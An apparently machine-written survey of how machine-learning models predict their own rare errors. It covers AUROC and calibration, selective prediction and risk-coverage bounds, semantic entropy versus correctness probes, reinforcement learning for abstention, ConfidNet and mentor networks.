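# Learning to predict one's own rare errors from few and noisy labels

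## What it means to predict one's own errors

In machine learning, error prediction is the task of estimating which of a model's outputs are wrong before anyone has checked them. A hospital might use these estimates to choose which automated scan readings a doctor should review, and a drone might use them to stop when it may have misread the terrain. The estimates can come from the model itself or from a second system. Either way, a model that is rarely wrong provides few errors to learn from, and the labels identifying those errors are often incorrect.

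Suppose a language model answers 10,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and its owner wants to know which ones. The base model is the model that answers the questions. An error predictor is anything that scores how likely an answer is to be wrong, whether or not the score is a probability. An error label records whether a grader judged an answer right or wrong. Labels can differ from the truth, since a grader may mark a right answer wrong. The error rate is the share of answers that are truly wrong, here 1%. Because the owner is looking for errors, an error counts as a "positive" case, as a disease does in a medical test.

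Work on the problem began with machines for reading print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, described a recogniser with one channel for each character and another for rejection, and sought the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. VisionBib's bibliography page *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues* lists this as the first use of rejection in classification. Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, used a neural network to predict when a drone's vision system would fail. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, showed that a neural network classifier's own output probabilities separate many of its mistakes from its successes. Language models' ability to judge their own answers became a research subject with Kadavath,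 Conerly and colleagues (2022), who tested models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*.

### Which answers, how likely, how many

Predicting one's own errors can mean predicting which answers are wrong, how likely each answer is to be wrong, or how many are wrong in total. An error predictor can do well at one of these and badly at another.

To identify wrong answers, the predictor only has to rank the 100 wrong answers above the 9,900 right ones. The actual values of its scores do not matter. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) defines failure prediction, also called misclassification detection, in this way. The owner then picks a threshold and flags every answer that scores above it. Suppose this flags 300 answers, with the following result.

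| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,660 | 9,700 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of errors that the predictor flags, 60 out of 100, or 60%. Precision is the share of flags that are errors, 60 out of 300, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that the predictor flags, 240 out of 9,900, or 2.4%. (A false-alarm rate this low can sit beside a precision this poor only because errors are rare.)

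All three figures change with the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right answer. The example contains 100 × 9,900 = 990,000 pairs of one wrong and one right answer, and an AUROC of 0.9 means that the wrong answer scores higher in 891,000 of them. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that the AUROC is the same whether errors or successes are treated as the positive class. Precision and recall depend on that choice, so readers need to know which class a paper counted as positive to interpret its figures for them.

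Calibration is the agreement between a predictor's stated probabilities of error and the observed frequencies. If a calibrated predictor gives a set of answers a 10% chance of error, one in ten of them is wrong. Calibration is usually summarized by the expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated probability, measures the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency of error in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, a predictor might give 9,000 answers a 1% chance of error and another 1,000 a 10% chance. If 45 of the 9,000 (0.5%) and 55 of the 1,000 (5.5%) are wrong, the gaps are 0.5 and 4.5 percentage points, and the expected calibration error is 0.9 points. Kadavath and colleagues use ten equal-sized groups, but the grouping varies between studies and can change the result.

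Neither good calibration nor good ranking implies the other. A predictor that gives every one of the 10,000 answers a 1% chance of error is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it is useless for finding the errors. A predictor that gives each of the 100 wrong answers a 40% chance of error and each of the others 30% ranks them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. However, its calibration error is about 30 points, and its probabilities add up to about 3,000 expected errors.

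Something close to this second case occurs in practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier of handwritten digits that got 1.69% of 10,000 test images wrong, an error rate similar to the running example's. On those images, it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 86%, far too high for answers that were all wrong. But its probabilities were usually higher still on the images it classified correctly, so the AUROC was 97%.

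Repairing the probabilities therefore need not help anyone find the errors. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) notes that for this purpose temperature scaling, a standard correction that rescales a classifier's outputs, only moves the threshold at which one should reject a prediction. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, reach a similar conclusion for selective prediction, in which a model answers only when the estimated chance of error is low enough. Methods that can reorder the predictions help there, but corrections that preserve the order of the scores do little. Some authors also use "calibration" to mean ranking. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, distinguish a "discriminatory" sense of the word, which is ranking, from a "frequency" sense, and adopt the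 discriminatory one. The expected calibration error measures calibration in the frequency sense.

How many answers are wrong is a question about the whole set. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) states it formally. Let a_i be 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong; the accuracy is the average of a_i over all N answers, and the problem is to estimate that average as precisely as possible when one can label only n of them. No individual error need come to light. The plain method is to check a random sample and report the share that is right. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) combines such a sample with the model's own confidence on the unlabelled answers, in the form

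estimated accuracy = λ × (average confidence on the unlabelled answers) + average over the labelled answers of (a_i − λ × confidence),

where λ sets how much weight the confidence gets. Take λ = 1 and suppose that the base model's confidence averages 97%, which would imply 300 errors. If the labelled sample shows accuracy running two points above confidence, the estimate becomes 99%, or 100 errors. The labelled answers remove the bias and the unlabelled ones reduce the variance. An overconfident or underconfident model can therefore still contribute to a good estimate of its own error rate, provided that somebody has checked some of its answers.

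### Before the attempt and after it

A prediction made before an attempt is based on less information than one made afterwards. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) calls a model's estimate of its success before it tries a task "in-advance" confidence, and its estimate after it has produced an answer "after-the-fact" confidence. Most earlier work measured the after-the-fact kind. When an attempt is expensive or a failure does harm, only an in-advance estimate can help someone decide whether to begin.

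Kadavath and colleagues studied both versions. For the after-the-fact version, they showed a model one of its own answers and read off the probability it gave to the answer being true, which they called P(True). For the in-advance version, they trained the model, with an added output, to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each training question, so a question answered correctly 20 times had a true P(IK) of two thirds. A model that samples its answers may get the same question right once and wrong the next time, which the running example doesn't show, so even a perfect in-advance predictor can be uncertain whether the next answer will be right.

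Evidence is mixed on whether models estimate their success better after an attempt than before it. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared the two on 100 software tasks with three models that failed 65% to 78% of the time. Before the attempt, the estimating model could read the code but not run it; afterwards it also saw the proposed change. For all three models, the AUROC was slightly higher before the attempt than after it, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as embodied agents and found that every model judged the final outcome more accurately after the task than before it. However, confidence also rose, and calibration errors after the task still ranged from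 9.2% to 35.4%.

During a long task, an agent can also estimate its chance of error before it finishes. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compared the agent's confidence at the final step with its average confidence over the first 70% of the task. Final confidence was 15 points higher than that average when the agent turned out to be right and 6 points lower when it turned out to be wrong. Much of the useful signal therefore came after most of the work was done.

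The distinction between estimates made before and after an attempt is less clear for reasoning models, which write out their working before they reply. When asked whether it could solve a problem, such a model can solve it first and then report. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning budget to zero to get estimates made before the attempt on single-step coding tasks. Moran and Whiting trace an apparent success of self-prediction in mathematics to this shortcut.

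### The model itself or a second model

Who makes the prediction is a separate question from when it is made. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) defines a "correctness model" as any system that can give a confidence that a response to a query is correct. Such a system also predicts errors, because one minus that confidence is the predicted probability of an error. The definition covers both a language model that rates its own answers and a different model that rates those answers. Either can use the question and the answer together, or the question alone.

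An older survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), classifies rejectors by design. A "separated" rejector screens inputs without any information from the base model, a "dependent" one uses the base model's output, and an "integrated" one forms a single model with the base model. A separated rejector works with any base model but cannot use the information in that model's output. Daftry and colleagues chose to use only the input, reasoning that a system may be able to recognise a hard image even when it cannot interpret it.

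*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) sorts error predictors by the information available to them. Some have only the base model's prediction, others also have the input, and a third group has both plus a representation of the input. That representation may come from inside the base model or from an outside source, such as another network or a human expert. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, so it belongs to the third group. Probing can naturally be counted as self-prediction because it uses the base model's own states, but the probe needs error labels for training. Asking the model for its confidence requires labels only to check whether that confidence is reliable.

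A model can succeed at predicting its own errors without having self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues concede that a model trained to estimate P(IK) might be learning how hard a question is in general. If the 100 wrong answers in the example all fall on questions that most models get wrong, a predictor with no information about the base model could find them. A fair test therefore needs a second predictor for comparison. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) train one probe on the base model's activations and another on those of a different model reading the same questions. Both probes learn to predict whether the base model answers correctly, so if the first does better, the difference may reflect knowledge that only the base model has.

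### Why the problem is hard

If errors were common, labels plentiful and graders reliable, most of this would be ordinary supervised learning. But the error in the running example has a frequency of 1%, which is at the upper edge of the range that Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction*, class as "extremely rare". Many experiments on error prediction involve much more common errors, such as the software study with its failure rates of 65% to 78%, and their results may not carry over to rare ones. In robotics, the errors of most interest are even rarer. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) avoids learning to predict navigation failure directly from sensor data because catastrophic failures are too rare to provide enough training examples.

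Rare errors are even harder to learn from when few answers are labelled. If a model is wrong 1% of the time and its owner can check only 200 answers, a random sample will contain two errors on average. By comparison, Xiao and colleagues trained each of their single-model predictors on close to 10,000 labelled answers. One of their base models was wrong on 21.2% of its questions, so a training set of that size would contain about 2,000 errors.

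Automatic grading takes less effort but produces less accurate labels. Kadavath and colleagues graded trivia answers by comparing strings of text, which can mark a right answer wrong because of its wording. Xiao and colleagues used a second language model with access to the correct answers. Suppose that a grader catches all 100 real errors in the example but also marks 2% of the 9,900 right answers wrong. It then records 298 errors, but 198 of them are right answers.

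No amount of clean data would remove the remaining difficulty. If a base model can detect that an answer is probably wrong, it is not obvious why it would give that answer. It might instead avoid the errors it can predict, leaving only those it can't.

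## Declining to answer when an error is likely

In selective prediction, a model identifies its doubtful answers, withholds them, and leaves those questions to a person. This is the modern form of Chow's channel for rejected characters. Rabanser and Papernot define a selective classifier as a pair (h, g), where h answers each input x and g gives that answer a confidence score. The owner chooses a threshold τ, and the model returns h(x) if the score is at least τ and abstains otherwise.

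Every threshold determines the coverage, which is the share of inputs that the model answers, and the selective risk, which is the error rate among those answers. Lowering the threshold from its strictest setting traces out the risk-coverage curve, which ends at full coverage, where the selective risk equals the model's error rate. The curve stays close to zero over most of its length if the score is good, and is flat if the score is useless, because the model is then wrong equally often whichever inputs it answers.

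### The best possible curve

Suppose 20 of a model's 1,000 answers would be wrong, and the model abstains on 50 of the questions. The benefit depends on which 50 it picks.

| Choice of the 50 | Errors withheld | Errors among the 950 answers given | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (on average) | 1 | 19 | 2.0% |
| Catching half of the errors | 10 | 10 | 1.05% |
| Perfect ordering | 20 | 0 | 0% |

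In the middle case the model also withholds 40 right answers. It abstains 50 times to avoid 10 errors, which is worth doing only if one error is worse than five abstentions.

A simple count gives the limit on what any ordering can do. Let a be the model's accuracy when it answers everything, and c the coverage. Then

best possible accuracy = 1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a.

All of a model's answers can be right only if it answers no more questions than it has right answers for. Here the accuracy a on all questions is 0.98, so at 95% coverage the highest possible accuracy is 100%. With only 10 abstentions in 1,000 questions, coverage is 99%. Even if all 10 abstentions are on questions the model would get wrong, 10 errors remain in 990 answers, an accuracy of 0.98/0.99, or about 99.0%.

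Rabanser and Papernot use the term "selective classification gap" for the distance between this bound and a model's actual accuracy at the same coverage. The gap is 1.05 percentage points in the middle row of the table. To compare methods, they add up the gap over all coverages, which gives the excess area under the risk-coverage curve.

The gap area needs careful interpretation when errors are rare, because it depends on the number of errors as well as on how well the score ranks them. If a model has accuracy a, abstaining at random keeps its accuracy at a for any coverage and gives a gap area of a × ln(1/a), which is 0.0198 for a model that is right 98% of the time. An accurate model with a worthless score can therefore have a smaller gap area than a weak model with a very good score.

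### Two ways to lose accuracy

Real curves fall short of the bound for two reasons, and the gap splits exactly between them. Let η_h(x) be the probability that the model's answer to x is right, given everything that x reveals. It can lie strictly between 0 and 1, since two patients may have identical scans and different diagnoses. The best ranking that anyone could build from the inputs accepts the answers with the highest η_h first. Adding and subtracting the accuracy of that ranking gives

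gap = (bound − accuracy of the best ranking) + (accuracy of the best ranking − accuracy of the actual ranking).

The first part is the loss that remains even with the best ranking, because the inputs leave some uncertainty unresolved. The second is the loss from ranking badly, and a better error predictor can reduce only this part.

Suppose the 20 expected errors come from 200 doubtful questions, each with a 10% chance of a wrong answer, and the other 800 answers are certain to be right. The best ranking uses all 50 abstentions on doubtful questions. The remaining 150 doubtful questions produce 15 expected errors in 950 answers, an error rate 1.6 percentage points above the bound of zero. A weaker score that uses only 20 of its 50 abstentions on doubtful questions leaves 180 of them and 18 expected errors, which adds another 0.3 points. The total gap is then 1.9 points, hardly better than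 with random abstention, but a perfect error predictor would close only a sixth of it. If the errors had instead come from 20 questions that the model was certain to get wrong, a perfect predictor could have removed them all.

Rabanser and Papernot also break the gap down further, bounding it by the sum of five terms. They state the bound for problems with two possible labels, 0 and 1, and write η(x) for the probability that the true label is 1.

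- The Bayes term is the average of 1 − max{η, 1 − η} over the accepted inputs, which is the chance that even the best possible answer is wrong.
- The approximation term is the average of |η_h − η| over the same inputs. Its purpose is to measure how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one.
- The ranking term is the second part of the exact split.
- The statistical term, C√(ln(1/δ)/n), allows for chance in a test set of n examples. C is a constant and δ is the probability that the bound fails.
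- The last term collects imperfect training and any shift between the training data and the data met in use.

As written, this bound is false. A counterexample is a classifier that always answers 1 when every input has true label 1 with probability 0.4. Its accuracy is 0.4 on any subset, so at 40% coverage the perfect-ordering bound is 1 and the gap is 0.6. The Bayes term is 0.4. The approximation term is zero because η_h and η coincide wherever the classifier answers 1, even if 0 is the better answer. The ranking term is also zero because all inputs are alike. With unlimited test data and no shift, the terms add up to 0.4, which is less than the gap of 0.6.

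The inequality holds again if the approximation term is replaced with the average of max{η, 1 − η} − η_h, the accuracy actually lost to a poor classifier. But this new term and the Bayes term always sum to the selective risk, which the gap can never exceed, so the bound holds without the ranking term. The finer terms usefully list causes, each with its own remedy (cleaner labels, a stronger classifier, a better score, a larger test set), but the two-part split is the one to use for dividing up the lost accuracy.

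### Why rescaling confidence catches no more errors

Correcting the scores without changing their order cannot change the ranking part of the gap. Suppose the model in the example gives its answers an average 10% chance of error, when the true rate is 2%. Dividing every stated chance by five corrects the average, but the 50 answers with the highest stated chance of error stay the same. The model therefore abstains on the same questions and makes the same mistakes on the rest.

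Temperature scaling divides a classifier's raw outputs by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. This never changes how inputs rank by confidence when there are two possible labels, but it can when there are three or more. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two inputs whose raw outputs are (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). At T = 1, the inputs' top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, so the first input ranks higher. At T = 3, they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second ranks higher. Such swaps depend on how probability is spread over the runner-up labels, and Rabanser and Papernot expect them to have little effect in practice.

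Their experiments bear this out. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, Rabanser and Papernot compared four ways of scoring the answers of a small convolutional network:

| Score | Expected calibration error | Gap area |
|---|---|---|
| Highest output probability | 0.142 | 0.086 |
| The same after temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.085 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.116 | 0.081 |
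| Ensemble of five networks | 0.019 | 0.065 |

Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the calibration error but barely reduced the gap. Self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples while the network learns, reduced the gap a little. The ensemble, which averages five separately trained networks, reduced it most, because averaging can reorder the answers. On photographs of 196 types of car, Rabanser and Papernot again found that temperature scaling improved calibration but did not reduce the gap.

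A correction can also make the ranking worse. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), suggested binning and vector scaling (which adjusts each category's output separately) to improve the ranking. Two months later, Rabanser and Papernot advised against both. Histogram binning, for instance, gives every answer in a bin the same score, which removes any ranking within the bin.

Larger networks had much smaller gap areas than the small one, 0.033 and 0.031 for plain output probability. Rabanser and Papernot take such results as evidence that limited capacity widens the gap, but part of the improvement must come from the larger networks making fewer errors. They also tested the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3 language model on two multiple-choice benchmarks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the larger model had a lower error rate (25.5%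 against 40.4%) and a smaller gap area (0.082 against 0.107). Random abstention at those error rates would have given areas of 0.219 for the larger model and 0.308 for the smaller, so the larger model's gap was 37% of the random one and the smaller model's was 35%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, both figures are 35%. By this measure, the larger model had a smaller gap because it made fewer errors, not because it ranked its answers better.

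Several earlier methods gave a classifier a separate output for abstaining and trained it to use that output. *Towards Better Selective Classification* attributes their success to better classifiers rather than to the separate output, and reports better results when the ordinary classification scores determine whether to abstain.

Any score can become less reliable when the data change. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests, the gap widened as images were more heavily corrupted, and it was also wide on tissue images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. A threshold that gave an acceptable error rate during testing may therefore not do so afterwards.

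### When a language model is confidently wrong

Language models rarely answer from a fixed list of labels, so their output probabilities are harder to turn into a score. A popular substitute is semantic entropy. The system samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes −Σ p_k ln p_k, where p_k is the share of answers in group k. The entropy is zero if all the answers agree and ln 2, about 0.69, if they split evenly between two meanings.

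A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has zero entropy. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, measured how much this matters for four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which were wrong on roughly 30% of questions. They compared semantic entropy with a correctness probe, which uses only the activations for the question to predict, before the model answers, whether its answer will be right. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, the AUROC for detecting wrong answers was as follows.

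| Model | Correctness probe | Semantic entropy | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.888 | 0.844 | +0.044 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.884 | −0.071 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.750 | 0.823 | −0.073 |

Neither the probe nor entropy is always better, and their scores are only moderately correlated, with rank correlations between 0.34 and 0.54. For Qwen, a large share of answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of almost exactly zero. The probe gave different risk scores to answers with nearly identical entropy, and the wrong ones often scored higher.

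Ties of this kind limit how far abstaining can lower the selective risk. If 900 of the 1,000 answers in the earlier example have zero entropy, and 12 of the 20 errors are among them, abstaining on the other 100 lowers the error rate from 2% to 12 in 900, or 1.3%. No stricter threshold can lower it further, because the remaining 900 answers all have the same score. The AUROC can still look acceptable because it averages over every pair of right and wrong answers, while a strict error target depends only on the answers that the model is surest of.

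Phillips and colleagues found such a floor on Ministral's error rate on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. No threshold on entropy alone brought the error rate down to 15% or below unless the model answered hardly any questions. When they tuned a threshold to a strict target on one set of questions, the error rate on new questions was well above the target. Combining entropy with the probe's output in a logistic regression lowered the floor and brought the achieved error rates closer to their targets.

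Averaged over the four models, the combination improved on entropy alone in most comparisons across three benchmarks. The main exception was semantic entropy on MedicalQA, the hardest of the three, where neither the probe nor the combination reliably brought error rates closer to their targets. The probe needs error labels, which entropy does not. All three benchmarks have short answers. The strict targets were error rates of 5% to 15%, far above the 2% that the model in the example starts with.

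### Training a model to abstain well

A probe leaves the base model unchanged, but the model itself can also be trained to state higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* using reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and learns from a reward for each. Standard training of this kind gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the stated confidence. A calibration-based variant subtracts a penalty of (s − y)², where s is the stated confidence and y is the standard reward.

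Luo and colleagues derived their reward from the area under the risk-coverage curve, which for N answers is the average of the selective risk over coverages of 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. A wrong answer in which the model has the most confidence counts against it at every one of these coverages, and one in which it has the least counts only at full coverage. Adding up the contributions gives each answer a weight. With four answers, the weights from least to most confident are

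1/4 = 0.25, 1/4 + 1/3 = 0.58, 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 = 1.08, and 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 = 2.08.

The area only penalises errors, but Luo and colleagues also reward right answers, adding an answer's weight if it is right and subtracting it if it is wrong. In the four-answer case, the most confident error is penalised eight times as heavily as the least confident one. A true ranking would require scoring the whole dataset at each step, so they ranked 1,536 responses at a time, 32 for each of 48 questions.

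In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, was trained on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The dataset, made for earlier work on calibration training, leaves out some of the paragraphs needed for many of the questions. On new questions of this type, the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) was 0.44 with the new method, 0.51 with calibration training and 0.56 with standard training. Among the 10% of answers with the highest confidence, 66.0% were right with the new method, compared with 53.5% with calibration training and 45.5% with standard training. The new method was less well calibrated than calibration training, with an expected calibration error of 0.24 against 0.05. Over five runs with some randomness in the answers, its lead in area over calibration training shrank from 0.07 to 0.03.

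The new version's stated confidence differed much more between right and wrong answers than that of the other two versions. Luo and colleagues looked only at questions that all three got right or all three got wrong, so differences in accuracy don't explain this. The standard version stated an average confidence of 1.00 when right and 0.98 when wrong, compared with 0.45 and 0.39 for the calibrated version and 0.89 and 0.52 for the new version.

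It is less clear how much of this requires special training. When Luo and colleagues measured confidence by the share of eight sampled answers that agreed, instead of by stated confidence, the version with standard training reached an area of 0.37. This was better than the new method's 0.44 with stated confidence, but it took eight times the computation for each question. With sampling, the new method reached 0.35, only slightly better than standard training. Errors were also very common in these tests. The new version was wrong 43% of the time even in the more confident half of its answers.

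The last test imitated a medical deployment. On MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, all three versions were wrong 41% to 43% of the time. Luo and colleagues used 1,272 questions to look for a confidence threshold above which answers would be 75% accurate, then applied it to 1,273 others. The version with standard training had no such threshold, since its accuracy was only 66.6% even at maximum confidence. Temperature scaling narrowed its confidence to between 0.38 and 0.62 but left that accuracy at 66.6%, as expected of a correction that preserves the order of confidence scores.

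With the new method, the model answered 3.0% of the second set of questions and got 78.9% of those right. With calibration training, it answered 1.4% and got 72.2% right, below the target. Luo and colleagues conclude that their method controls errors better, but these percentages represent only 30 right answers out of 38 and 13 out of 18. One more right answer would have put the calibrated version at 77.8%, above the target, and two fewer would have put the new one at 73.7%, below it. Certifying an error rate takes far more labelled answers than the 38 and 18 here.

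## Networks trained to predict a model's failures

Phillips and colleagues' correctness probe is one of many error predictors trained on a record of the base model's mistakes. To build one, a developer freezes the base model, runs it on examples with known answers, and records which of its answers are wrong. The developer then trains a second network to predict whether each answer is wrong, using the input, the base model's output, its activations, or a combination of these.

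The simplest choice is a linear probe. *ContactGuard* (2026) uses one to predict whether a robot's grasp will fail before the gripper touches the object. Its features come from a frozen world model, a network that predicts the state of the scene after a planned movement. For standardised features z, the probability of failure is σ(w·z + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Training chooses w and b to minimise

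½‖w‖² + ρ × Σ s_i × (−ln of the probability given to the recorded outcome of example i).

The first term discourages large weights, and ρ sets how much the data count relative to it. The factor s_i = N/(2N_c) corrects for class imbalance, where N is the number of examples and N_c is the number with the same outcome as example i. With 100 errors in 10,000 answers, s_i is 50 for each error and about 0.51 for each right answer, so the two groups count equally. This inflates the predicted probabilities of error. An answer with a true 1% chance of error has odds of 1 to 99, which the correction multiplies by 99, so the probe outputs 50%.

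### What the second network should predict

A right/wrong label records only one bit about each answer, but a classifier's output contains more. Take four answers from a classifier with ten classes:

| Answer | Top probability | Probability of the true class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, confident | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Right, unsure | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Wrong, unsure | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
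| Wrong, confident | 0.95 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The usual confidence score is the top probability, which does not distinguish a confident error from a confident right answer. When the classifier errs, the top probability belongs to a wrong class, and it is high whenever the classifier strongly prefers that class. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, proposed the probability of the true class as a better target.

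If the true-class probability is above 1/2, the answer is right, because no other class can have as much. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the answer is wrong, because the top class always has at least 1/K. Between these thresholds, the answer can be right or wrong. In the middle rows of the table, the wrong answer has a higher true-class probability than the right one. The loss is −ln of the true-class probability, so with ten classes, a loss below ln 2 (0.69) means a right answer and a loss above ln 10 (2.30) means a wrong one.

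Dividing the true-class probability by the top probability removes the overlap, since the ratio is 1 for every right answer and less than 1 for every wrong one. But the ratio may be harder for a network to learn, because all right answers have the same target.

Computing any of these quantities requires knowing the right answer, so in use the second network has to estimate them, and the guarantees do not extend to its estimates. A good estimate of the true-class probability is also not the same as the chance of being right. For example, if a two-class classifier assigns each of its answers a probability of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, the true-class probability averages 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

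### ConfidNet and the shortage of training errors

Corbière and colleagues named their second network ConfidNet. It takes the features from the base model's next-to-last layer, passes them through five further layers, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average squared difference between that number and the true-class probability. A second stage also adjusts a copy of the base model's feature layers that only ConfidNet uses, while the unchanged original still classifies the images.

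The results below are for handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-100. The area under the precision-recall curve averages precision over all levels of recall, with errors as the positive class. Random scores would give an area equal to the error rate.

| Base model | Error rate | AUROC, top probability | AUROC, ConfidNet | Precision-recall area, top probability | Precision-recall area, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
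| Digits, one hidden layer | under 3% | 0.971 | 0.978 | 0.377 | 0.574 |
| Digits, convolutional | under 3% | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.351 | 0.459 |
| CIFAR-100 | about 34% | 0.857 | 0.863 | 0.720 | 0.737 |

ConfidNet's advantage in precision-recall area was largest where errors were rarest, although the AUROC hardly moved.

The main difficulty was finding errors to learn from, because a base model that fits its training set well makes few mistakes on it. On CIFAR-100, the base model got 95.6% of its training images right but only 66.0% of validation images. A thousand training images therefore gave about 44 errors, while a thousand new ones would have given 340.

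Corbière and colleagues tried to remedy this by training the error predictor on a held-out tenth of the data, which the base model had not seen. On digits, this made the predictor much worse. The area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.573 to 0.334 for the simpler base model and from 0.439 to 0.342 for the convolutional one. Both base models were right on more than 97% of images in both the training and held-out sets, so the smaller held-out set contained no more errors than the training set. On CIFAR-100, where the base model did far worse on new images, the area rose slightly, from 0.737 to 0.739. Holding out more data would provide more errors but make the base model worse.

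The shortage is also a reason to prefer a graded target. When the model gives the true class a probability of 0.55, its answer is right, but the image was nearly misclassified. A graded target includes this information for the second network to learn from, whereas a right/wrong label is the same for this image as for any other success. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photographs, the graded target gave a precision-recall area of 0.499 and the right/wrong label 0.480. On road scenes, where the task is to classify every pixel, the areas were 0.505 and 0.490. These gains are small, and the graded target still requires the true label of every training example.

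### Predicting the loss alongside the answer

ConfidNet's training starts after the base model's has finished. A two-headed network trains both together: shared layers feed one output that gives the answer and another that gives a predicted loss. If ℓ is the actual loss on an example and ℓ̂ the predicted one, training minimises

ℓ + λ × (ℓ̂ − ℓ)²,

where λ sets the importance of the second head. The second term has to treat ℓ as a fixed number. Otherwise the network could reduce that term by changing its answers to make their loss easier to predict. The developer can also stop the second term from changing the shared layers. This leaves the answers exactly as they would have been, but the loss head must then work with features chosen for another purpose.

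A head that predicts the model's loss provides an estimate with every answer and adds almost no computation. But its target changes during training, because the loss falls as the answers improve, and on a memorised training set the loss ends up near zero almost everywhere. Loss is also unbounded, so a few confident errors can dominate training. If the true class has a probability of 0.0001, the loss is 9.2, and a head that predicts zero incurs a squared error of 85. With the true-class probability as the target, the squared error can never exceed 1. Gollakota and colleagues also identify a theoretical limit, which is that a loss predictor can outperform the base model's own estimate of its loss only if the base model is miscalibrated on some group of inputs.

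A head that works on one kind of data may fail on another. *FoMo-X* (2026) describes a head added to a frozen outlier detector, a model that looks for unusual records in a table of data. The head had to estimate the detector's AUROC on a whole dataset without labels. It was very accurate on artificial data from the simulator used in training, but its predictions on real datasets were only noise, probably because it relied on regularities peculiar to the simulator.

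### Mentor networks

An error predictor can also work without the base model's activations. Han and Zhang (2025), in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, trained separate image networks, which they call mentors, to predict from the image alone whether a base model would misclassify it. A mentor has two outputs. One imitates the base model's probabilities for all classes, and the other gives the probability that the base model is right. Training moves gradually from the first task to the second. In one test on CIFAR-10, leaving out the imitation lowered the mentors' accuracy from 64.9% to 59.3%.

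The base models were ResNet50 (a convolutional network) and ViT (a transformer). ResNet50 was wrong on 3.0% of CIFAR-10 images, 15.5% of CIFAR-100 images and 23.9% of images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. ViT's error rates were somewhat lower. Han and Zhang trained the mentors on 70% of each standard test set, which neither base model had trained on, and tested them on the rest.

They compared mentors trained on three kinds of images: ordinary ones, ones distorted by noise or blur, and ones under adversarial attack, meaning small pixel changes designed to make the base model err. A mentor's accuracy is the average of its accuracy on the base model's right answers and on its wrong ones, so guessing gives 50%. Averaged over tests on all three kinds of images, mentors trained on attacked images did best. The attacks had to be weak, because on CIFAR-10 a mentor's accuracy fell from 74.3%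 to 49.7% as the largest permitted change to a pixel rose from 1/255 to 8/255 of the full range.

Han and Zhang's explanation is that slightly altered images lie close to the boundary between the base model's right and wrong answers, and so show where that boundary runs. A simpler explanation is that attacks give the mentor more errors to learn from. ResNet50 misclassifies only about 210 of the 7,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images in a mentor's training set. Han and Zhang did find that tripling the training images by adding ordinary and noisy ones raised accuracy only from 74.3% to 77.5%, and that training on all nine sources of error raised it to 78.4%. But they did not test whether a mentor learns more from 210 errors on attacked images than from 210 on ordinary ones.

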